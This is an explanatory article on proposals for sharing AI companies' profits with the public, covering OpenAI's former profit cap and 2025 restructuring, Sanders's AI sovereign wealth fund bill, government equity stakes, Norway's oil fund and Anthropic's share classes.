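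The result also depends on who spends the money. A forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that a chief executive who personally owns a few per cent of the profits might direct perhaps half of them under such a clause. People that rich often have political aims that they can present as philanthropy. In the model, the winner would then value the donation almost as highly as its own profit, the losers would dislike it almost as much as the winner's profit, and the race would be as fierce as before. O'Keefe and colleagues want independent oversight of the spending, but they also suggest giving companies some influence over it to encourage them to sign.

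### OpenAI's profit cap

The nearest thing to a real test is the cap that OpenAI put on investors' returns in 2019. TechCrunch reported at the time that somebody who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything more would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If the $10 million had bought 1% of OpenAI and the company had issued no new shares since, the stake would be worth $12.5 billion at the latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. The investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $11.5 billion.

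The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, another forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It also cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged.

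OpenAI has never published the full terms, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose investors and staff put in $100 billion and their returns are capped at an average of ten times that, so they can receive $1 trillion before the nonprofit gets anything. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive under that cap, under a cap that had risen by 20% a year for ten years (to $6.2 trillion), and from the 26% stake it got in 2025.

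| Total value paid out | Fixed cap | Cap after ten years of 20% rises | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0 | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $93.8 trillion | $26 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with shares if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion in total, and better with the fixed cap above that. The rising cap would have had no effect if the company took long enough to succeed. After 15 years it would be $15.4 trillion, so a company that paid out $10 trillion would owe the nonprofit nothing.

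### Why OpenAI removed it

In May 2025 Altman told staff that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AGI companies (OpenAI (2025)). Everyone would hold ordinary shares instead. He expected the company to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to serve everyone who wanted its products. He also told reporters that the new structure would be easier to understand and would help with acquisitions (Fortune (2025)).

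Altman's appeal to competition is an odd reason to drop the cap if the cap was meant to deal with a windfall. Competition makes a windfall less likely, but it doesn't make capping one more expensive. A high cap would cost investors little if OpenAI remained one company among many, and a great deal only if it became dominant, which is the case the cap was meant for.

The reason makes more sense if it is about raising money. A single-digit cap can limit returns long before a company dominates a market, and investors had little reason to accept one when they could invest in a rival such as Anthropic without a cap. SoftBank made part of its $40 billion investment in April 2025 conditional on a change of this kind. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned five years earlier that money might move to companies that hadn't made such promises, and OpenAI's experience suggests they were right.

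OpenAI could make the change without breaking a contract with the public. It had said in its 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and that its firm commitment was to the mission.

### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control entirely. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could resist because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After more than a year of negotiation, both attorneys general agreed, on 27 and 28 October 2025, not to object to a revised plan.

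The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. This restores a little of what the cap did, since the Foundation's share would grow if the company did extremely well. But OpenAI has not said how many shares are involved, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out, so outsiders can't work out how much the Foundation's share would grow.

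The attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.
- The company must supply the Foundation with technology and staff time that it reasonably needs, free of charge.

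The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board may give up. None of the conditions fixes the Foundation's share of the profits, prevents new share sales from reducing it, or requires the company to pay anything out.

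Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the safety rule and the committee's powers. The blogger thezvi criticises the financial terms in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, arguing that the nonprofit had owned the bulk of the profits in a company worth well over $500 billion and gave most of that up. He compares the result to talking a mugger down to half your money, though he accepts that the original plan would have been far worse.

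OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, sees it as a gain because the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). The table above supports both views. The Foundation exchanged an uncertain claim on enormous profits for a definite claim on ordinary ones. That may be a good deal for a charity that wants to fund medical research this decade, but it removes most of the protection against the outcome that worried Altman in 2019.

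### What the Foundation has done since

The OpenAI Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026)). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its holdings. American foundations must normally spend 5% each year, which would have been more than $8 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held the shares for only two months and could not sell them on a public market.

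It has promised much more. Taylor announced an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks, without giving a deadline. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a total of $50 million in grants to 163 American nonprofits, the second round of that size. At $50 million a year, spending $25 billion would take 500 years.

OpenAI published a new statement of its aims in June 2026, when it filed for a stock market listing (Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026)). Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, write that the company wants to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They also write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates". The plan doesn't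 specify how large the share would be or who would pay it. It also contains no cap, whereas the 2019 announcement gave a number for one and named who would receive the excess.

By July OpenAI was also discussing a 5% stake for the US government, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). In late September Altman postponed the listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI had lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026), so neither a cap nor a windfall clause would have produced any money from that year's business.

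### Public benefit corporations and founders' pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a for-profit company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter. Directors can therefore turn down a profitable plan for the sake of that purpose with less fear of a lawsuit.

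The law doesn't specify how much weight the purpose must get or require the company to give away any profit. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how the company weighs its purpose. The Not For Private Gain campaign warned the attorneys general that under the ordinary rules OpenAI would have no enforceable duty to put its mission first. The conditions of October 2025 created such a duty only for safety. Directors can still weigh the mission against investors' returns when they decide what to do with profits. Anthropic's special voting arrangements govern control of the company but don't set aside any of its profits.

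Some founders and backers of AI companies have also promised to give away much of their own wealth. People who sign the Giving Pledge promise at least half their fortune to charity. Altman and his husband signed it in 2024, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's first backers, signed with his wife in 2018, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

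The Giving Pledge isn't legally binding, and signers choose the causes and the timing. It also covers only what the founders own. Altman's fortune comes mostly from other startups, so his pledge would pass on little of a windfall at OpenAI. If founders held a tenth of a company and gave away 80% of their stake, 8% of the company's value would go to charity. Personal pledges could still move very large sums, since 8% of a $2 trillion company is $160 billion, nearly as much as the OpenAI Foundation is worth.

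### Can a promise survive the money?

OpenAI dropped its profit cap after six years, while it was still losing money, because it needed more capital than investors would provide on those terms. Any lab that has to keep raising money will face the same pressure to drop a promise to share its profits. If anything, the pressure should grow as a windfall comes closer, because more of what investors are paying for is then the chance of profits that the promise would give away.

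Some of the original promise survived because the attorneys general could treat the nonprofit's interest as charitable property and go to court to protect it. The nonprofit's own board was in a weaker position, since it was supposed to defend the charity's claim while overseeing a company that wanted to be rid of that claim. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director but one also sat on the company's board, and the settlement required only one more to leave the company's board within a year. If the company asks the Foundation to give up something else, largely the same people will be on both sides.

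A windfall clause would do better on this point if the distributor had its own board and lawyers and no directors in common with the company, and better still if the company handed over shares at the start instead of promising cash later. When Google filed to go public in 2004, it said it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and it followed through the next year. A distributor that already owns shares doesn't have to persuade the company to keep its word, although its stake can shrink when the company sells new shares. Giving away 1% of a company costs the other owners little, but giving away enough to matter in a world where one company earned a tenth of all output would cost them a great deal from the first day. A lab short of capital is unlikely to do that voluntarily unless its rivals have to do the same.

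## How could the public own a share of the profits?

An AI company that promises to share a windfall puts itself at a disadvantage against rivals that don't, but a government can require every company in its territory to share. The United States government already has a claim on AI profits through its corporate income tax, which takes 21% of what companies earn after deductions. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI and President Donald Trump all argued that the public should also own shares in AI companies.

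### Cash, state funds and shares for everyone

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies the proposals by how much control they give people over the companies and machines that earn the income. Under a universal basic income, the government taxes the owners and pays everyone cash, so citizens' only control comes from electing the people who set the taxes. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and spends or hands out the dividends. The state can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives people even more control, because each citizen owns shares directly.

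Nick Bostrom, who also suggested the windfall clause, prefers to rely on ordinary investors. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving AGI to private companies working under government safety rules. People, funds and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares in these companies, but nobody would receive them free.

| Route | Who owns the companies | What a citizen receives | Example |
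|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and cash payments | Private investors | Regular payments | Elon Musk's "universal high income" |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, in part | Payments or public services | Norway's oil fund |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, in part | Shares and their dividends | "Trump accounts" for American children |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys in | Whatever their own shares earn | Anthropic's stock market listing |

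Trump accounts are a very small version of universal basic capital. Under a 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into a stock index fund for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. At a return of 8% a year, that grows to about $4,000 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

A public stake in a company can raise as much money as a higher tax on its profits. Suppose a company earns $100 billion, pays 21% in tax and distributes the other $79 billion to its shareholders. A 5% public stake would bring in $3.95 billion, as much as raising the company's tax rate from 21% to about 25%. The public gains more from shares when a company reinvests everything, because the company then reports little taxable profit while its shares gain value. A public stake would also remain in place if the tax law changed.

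If people can buy shares, the government could pay them cash and let them decide whether to invest it. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might give them capital instead. People might save too little, perhaps because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very rich owners, much as one person's vaccination protects others. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals can, especially in private companies.

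People who are given shares may sell them. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling whole industries. A universal basic capital scheme would probably need limits on selling, which would make it more like a state fund.

### Taxes that still work when wages fall

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes raise about 85% of American federal revenue, and most of that comes out of people's pay. If AI cut wages, revenue would fall just as more people needed support.

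In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose relying mainly on consumption taxes while machines are replacing workers but people still consume much of what the economy produces. A sales tax applies to shareholders spending their dividends as well as to workers spending their wages, and it doesn't apply to profits that owners reinvest. People who live on government payments would pay it too, so those payments would need to be larger.

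Consumption taxes would no longer be enough if AI systems did most of the work and used most of the output to build more AI, because people's spending would then be a small part of the economy. Governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting the tax rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. The right rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income later.

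Suppose the world's AI capital is worth $100 trillion and grows 30% a year if nobody takes anything out. A government that took all the growth would collect $30 trillion every year. If it took 4% of the stock each year, it would collect only $4 trillion in the first year, but the stock would keep growing 26% a year. After ten years the government would collect about $40 trillion a year. In the simplest textbook version of the problem, the best share to take each year equals the rate at which people discount the future, so people patient enough to have a rate of only 4% would take 4%.

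A tax on computing or on tokens would be easier to collect, because most AI computing happens in a few large data centres. But it would raise the price of AI whether the seller was a monopolist or barely breaking even. A tax on profits would currently collect almost nothing from Anthropic, which has an operating loss. Two of the three chip companies with the largest profits are South Korean, so they pay most of their tax to South Korea.

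Amodei's position is closer to the tax route than to the fund route. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called progressive taxation the natural response to a very rich and very unequal economy, and said it could be general or aimed at AI companies in particular. He also warned billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax, they would get a badly designed one. The essay gives no rate and has not led to a bill. Trammell and Patel, who expect inequality to grow much further, think only a steep global tax on capital could stop it.

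### Sanders's 50% levy

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. Any company with more than $200 million of annual sales from AI would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. The existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as large a stake in the company.

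The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robots as well as companies that develop or sell large models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, so that the public would get half of that business only. After that, nobody in another line of business could own an AI company. As worded, the bill would therefore force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic.

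Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth $1.76 trillion at their latest valuations, so about three quarters of the $7 trillion would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and the AI divisions of firms such as Google and Microsoft. Investors have never priced most of those divisions separately, so the estimate is very rough.

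The payment is also less certain than the press release suggests. The bill would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year on cash payments or on things such as health care and housing. No payout could require the fund to sell shares. If the whole $350 billion came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. That is more than twice Nvidia's annual operating profit at its latest quarterly rate. Unless the fund chose to sell shares, Americans would probably get much less than $1,000 in the first years.

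Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, so it may get more support if Sanders reintroduces it, but Trump could veto it until January 2029.

### OpenAI's 5% and Trump's stakes

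OpenAI published its own plan in April 2026 in a policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. According to The Decoder, the paper proposed new taxes and a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, giving every citizen a stake. It also listed OpenAI among the few firms in which the gains might concentrate. On the page introducing the paper, OpenAI describes the ideas as "early and exploratory". By June the company had received more than 400 responses and had started to pick researchers to fund.

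Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the proposed gift was 1–5% of the company and that the talks had gone on for more than a year. When he met Sanders in June, Altman said he also wanted the public to have equity but couldn't support 50%, according to Fortune (2026). The Financial Times reported an offer of 5% in July (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026)). Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute similar stakes.

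The administration and OpenAI had not reached an agreement by early December. They had discussed the government taking a stake at the time of OpenAI's stock market listing, which Altman has since postponed. OpenAI could withdraw its offer at any time, whereas Sanders's bill would compel companies to hand over shares.

Trump has gone furthest in practice, though his government has bargained for shares in return for money or favours. In 2025 he ordered officials to set up a national sovereign wealth fund, according to The Washington Times (2025). That August the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had already won but not received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, according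 to Wilkins in *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas*, who also cites a Council on Foreign Relations count of 30 such deals, worth almost $27 billion.

In June 2026 Trump planned to meet AI companies to discuss giving Americans equity in them, but no legal mechanism for this existed (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Vice President JD Vance said Trump wanted everybody, particularly workers whose jobs AI had changed, to have a stake in what came next, and wasn't proposing to redistribute technology billionaires' wealth, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*.

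Trump's interest has since moved to Nvidia. He said in late November that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company (Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026)). The Capitalist's *Analyst* reported on 1 December that officials were discussing the idea but had made no formal approach and had not disclosed the size or terms of a stake.

The US government's profit on its Intel shares comes to $33 billion in under a year, or about $97 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. But a government that owns shares doesn't have to pay its citizens a dividend. It could spend the money on defence or use it to reduce its debt.

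### What each American would get

The table divides each stake among 340 million people. The last column assumes the fund pays out 5% of its value a year, as Sanders proposes. The Anthropic figure uses the company's fully diluted value of $2.26 trillion on 4 December.

| Public stake | Value | Per American | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion (March 2026) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
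| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $176 billion | $516 | $26 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.76 trillion | $5,160 | $258 |
| Sanders's fund, by his own estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

American workers earn about $12 trillion a year, or $35,300 per US resident. Sanders's fund would pay each person about $1,000 a year, or about 3% of that. OpenAI's gift would pay each person enough for one modest lunch a year. Neither could support people who had lost their jobs, although Sanders's payments would matter a good deal to a poor family of four.

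The sums change if AI companies earn what their most optimistic backers hope for. Suppose American AI companies made after-tax profits equal to a tenth of today's world output, or $11.8 trillion a year, and paid it all to shareholders.

| Public share | Yearly total | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the profits | $590 billion | $1,740 | $74 |
| 50% of the profits | $5.9 trillion | $17,350 | $740 |

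After a windfall, half of the profits would replace about half of today's American wages, and a family of four would receive $69,400 a year without working. So the size of the stake would matter much more after a windfall than it does now, and today's valuations are a poor guide to whether 5% is generous. But a 5% stake looks small in both cases. Even after a windfall, it would pay each American about $700 more than Sanders hopes to pay them from the start.

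As with Sanders's payment, nobody would get this much if the companies reinvested their profits instead of paying dividends.

### Norway's fund and the difference between oil and software

Supporters of a state fund usually point to Norway, which has saved its oil money since the 1990s. Its fund is worth $2.1 trillion and now contributes more to the government's budget than oil profits do, according to The Fulcrum. The fund holds about $375,000 for each of Norway's roughly 5.6 million people. To match that amount per person, the United States would need about $128 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Sanders's fund would be over three times as large as Norway's but would hold only about a twentieth as much per citizen.

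Norway uses the money to support public services, whereas Alaska sends each resident a cheque for around $1,000 a year. According to Prospect, advocates of an AI fund need to decide which they want. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, argues for reinvesting part of the proceeds in what the country will need later, instead of concentrating on dividends. But a government would find it hard to keep the money invested if a large part of the population had lost its income.

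Oil is much easier to tax than AI. A Norwegian oil field can't move, so a company that wants the oil has to accept Norway's terms, including a tax rate of 78%. The oil also belonged to the state before any company drilled for it. An AI model is a file that a company can copy to another country in hours, and the company's most valuable staff can move too. Data centres are harder to move, but companies choose where to build new ones every year.

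Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people produced. This is a serious moral argument, but it is weaker in practice. Norway could refuse to let companies drill for oil, whereas the United States can't easily take back text that companies have already used to train a model, and a foreign lab can train on the same text.

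A government has some power over AI companies, even those based abroad, because it controls access to customers in its country and can tax what they spend. The United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live and restricts exports of advanced chips.

Norway also sold its oil and bought shares in thousands of foreign companies in other industries. Sanders's fund would start with shares only in AI companies and have little freedom to sell them, so its value would rise and fall with the AI industry.

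### Would people still invest?

Critics of the bill told Columbia Gorge News that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The Hoover Institution expects populist politicians to ignore how such levies affect innovation.

The effect on investment depends on how the government gets its share. Suppose a data centre costs $1 trillion and investors want at least 8%, or $80 billion a year. If the government takes half of the shares free, the data centre has to earn $160 billion a year for investors to fund it. Projects that would earn between 8% and 16% don't get built, but a project that would earn 30% still does. A free stake therefore deters investment when AI companies earn only an ordinary return, but not when they earn enormous rents.

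Norway avoids this problem by sharing the costs. Under most of its oil tax, the state bears the same fraction of a company's investment as it later takes of the income. If the American government paid $500 billion towards the data centre and took half of the earnings, a project that earned 10% overall would still earn 10% for its private investors, so they would have no reason to turn it down. But the government would have to find the money first, and it would lose money too if the AI race turned out to have been wasteful. Paying half of the $4–8 trillion of AI investment forecast by the early 2030s would cost taxpayers $2–4 trillion.

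Sanders describes his levy as a one-time tax, but it would also apply to companies that reach its threshold later. A start-up would owe half of its shares as soon as its AI sales passed $200 million, so its investors would know from the beginning that they would lose half of their stake if it grew that large. A tax imposed only once, on existing companies, shouldn't discourage new investment much, provided that investors believe it won't be repeated, because they can't take back money they have already spent.

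The levy would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the levy, and the fund and the private owners hold half each. If the company sold $10 billion of new shares, it would have to give the fund the same number free. The company would then be worth $110 billion. The fund would own half of that, or $55 billion, and the new investors would own $10 billion. The old private owners would have $45 billion, which is $5 billion less than before the sale.

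This would hurt the labs more than the chipmakers, because the labs need outside money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and under the bill its existing private owners would have lost $61 billion to the fund. The same rule applies to shares that companies give their staff as pay. The bill would work better if the fund had to pay for any shares it took after the first levy, although its stake would shrink whenever it couldn't afford them.

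The bill addresses companies leaving the United States. If an American AI company moved its legal home abroad but kept mostly the same shareholders, or kept its managers and a quarter of its staff or income in the United States, the tax authorities would normally still treat it as American. That should cover an existing lab that moved its headquarters on paper, but not researchers who leave to start a new company in London or Abu Dhabi. The bill also can't stop customers from using Chinese open-weight models, which are only a few months behind American ones.

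A 5% stake in every leading lab would cause these problems on a much smaller scale. By the same calculation, a project would have to earn 8.4% instead of 8% to attract investors.

### Is it legal?

The American constitution doesn't let the government take private property without fair compensation, and opponents would argue that demanding half of a company's shares does that. Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity and puts it in the tax code, and courts rarely treat a tax as a seizure. Excise taxes are also exempt from the constitutional rule that any "direct" tax must be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. In *Moore v. United States*, a 2024 case about taxing shareholders on undistributed foreign profits, the Supreme Court didn't settle whether Congress may tax wealth. Nobody can be confident how it would rule on a tax that a company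 had to pay in its own shares.

OpenAI's gift avoids those questions but raises smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to put them in a separate body linked to the government. OpenAI's directors would also have to justify giving away $62.5 billion in shares. They could argue that the goodwill of the government that regulates OpenAI is very valuable to the company. That may be true, but it would make the gift look less generous.

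### What if the shares fall?

Fortune (2026) asks what would happen if AI companies proved unprofitable and their share prices fell. Sanders's office answers that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. That is right in a narrow sense, because the fund would have paid nothing for its shares and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company. But if AI shares fell by half, so would the fund, and the yearly payment would drop from about $1,030 to about $515, a loss for people who had come to rely on the money.

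Such falls are quite possible. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion in its latest financing and settled for $1.25 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the lower figure to a slump in AI shares and worries about spending on data centres.

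Spreading the fund over many industries, as OpenAI suggests, would make the payments steadier. But the case for holding AI shares in particular is that they insure people against falling wages. If a few AI companies took most of the economy's income, wages would probably be falling and the shares would be very valuable.

A public stake in the AI labs would not insure people against lost wages if AI replaced workers and competition passed the savings to customers. Wages would fall while the labs' profits stayed low, so a fund made up of their shares would be worth little. A tax on consumption or on all kinds of capital would still raise money, which is a good reason not to rely on a stake in the labs alone.

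### What Americans told pollsters

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Half of them read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 69% of this group supported the idea. The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported it. In July several news outlets reported the 69% figure as Americans' support for the Sanders plan.

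The difference between the two groups is about as large as chance might produce. It was bigger among Republicans, whose support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Neither version of the question mentioned costs, and people had to choose between supporting and opposing, with no "unsure" option. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists the wording among several reasons for caution.

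A few weeks later, a different question got nearly the opposite answer. In a July CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by Wilkins, only 19% thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, while 49% thought it inappropriate and 32% were undecided. Americans seem to favor owning AI companies more when the question mentions the public than when it mentions the government, even though a state fund involves both.

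Taxes may be the more popular route. In July, Verasight gave 1,000 adults seven ideas for AI policy and let them pick as many as they liked. The most common choice, at 39.9%, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, while only 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing (Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026)).

### What would people in other countries get?

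People outside the United States would get nothing under the American proposals. Sanders's bill would pay for a decent standard of living for people in the United States, and OpenAI's fund would pay American citizens. Yet one of the bill's findings is that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", because humanity's knowledge went into it. By that reasoning, a Nigerian novelist whose books were in the training data has as good a claim as an American one. OpenAI also writes in its paper that the solutions "must ultimately be global", but it offers shares to only one government.

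Sanders's levy would cost some foreigners money. It would halve the stakes in Anthropic that Singapore and Qatar hold through their state funds. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including shares in American technology companies, so Norwegians would also help pay for the American dividend.

Sharing the profits with everyone on Earth would make the payments very small. Sanders's $7 trillion fund would pay each of the world's eight billion people $44 a year, and OpenAI's 5% would pay 39 cents. After a windfall, half of the profits would pay each person $740 a year, or $17,350 if only Americans received the money. For the poorer half of humanity, $740 would be more than their wealth could earn, which is about $600 a year on average. No politician has asked American voters to share the money worldwide, which would mean giving up more than $16,000 a year each.

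Open Global Investment would let foreigners buy shares in AI companies, provided they could afford them. If everybody bought shares in proportion to their wealth and the industry earned $11.8 trillion a year, the poorest half of the world's people, who own 2% of all wealth, would receive $59 each a year. The richest tenth would receive about $11,000 each. Bostrom's scheme would still spread the profits much more widely between countries than a national project would, and it would give other governments a financial reason to want the leading companies to succeed. But it would do little to reduce inequality between people, so it would need to be combined with one of the other routes.

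A country without AI companies can also tax what its own people spend on AI. A sales tax on foreign AI services is easy to justify, but customers usually pay most of it. A tax aimed at the companies' profits risks retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main rules.

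Another option is for the public to buy less from AI companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues for AI that public institutions build and run, citing the Swiss model Apertus. Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a country that could do most of its office work with a similar model would send less money abroad and have less need for a share of the profits.

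## Is control of the profits harder to secure than ownership?

Windfall clauses, public funds and cash payments all give people a right to money that somebody else must hand over. Sceptics object that such a right is worth only as much as people's power to enforce it, and that superintelligence might leave most people with very little power.

The formula for valuing a steady profit can be adapted to show how much this matters. Suppose a payment of P arrives every year, and each year there is a chance h that it stops for good. If r is the return people could get elsewhere, the right to the payments is worth

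P(1 − h)/(r + h)

If the discount rate r is 8%, a secure income of $1,000 a year is worth $12,500. A 3% chance each year of losing that income reduces its value to about $8,800, and a 10% chance reduces it to $5,000, the same as a secure income of $400 a year.

The payments could stop because the people who run an AI company keep the money, or because a government spends it on something else. They could also stop because the recipients lose the power to insist on them, or because the AI no longer obeys its owners.

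### Shares that come with few votes

Anthropic has separated ownership from control more thoroughly than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on most matters | Yes |
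| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specific matters | None |

Anthropic's Class F stock consists of a single share, and issuing more stock doesn't reduce its voting power (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders decide by majority how to vote it, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes split the same way as the public's. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on.

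The founders also own ordinary shares. After the listing, each of the seven held about 3.2% of Class A, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, they owned about 9% of the company on a fully diluted basis. If they give away 80% of their wealth, as they have pledged, they would own less than 2% of the company and keep the same 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the Class F share. They would then own about 0.2% of Anthropic.

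Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold the founders to the company's mission. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and four were filled by October 2026. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and the chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The trust can replace most of the directors, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. He also thinks it looks better suited to running a company than to overseeing AI safety.

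The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would then become the most powerful body in the company. Directors would also begin serving overlapping three-year terms, which would make it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly.

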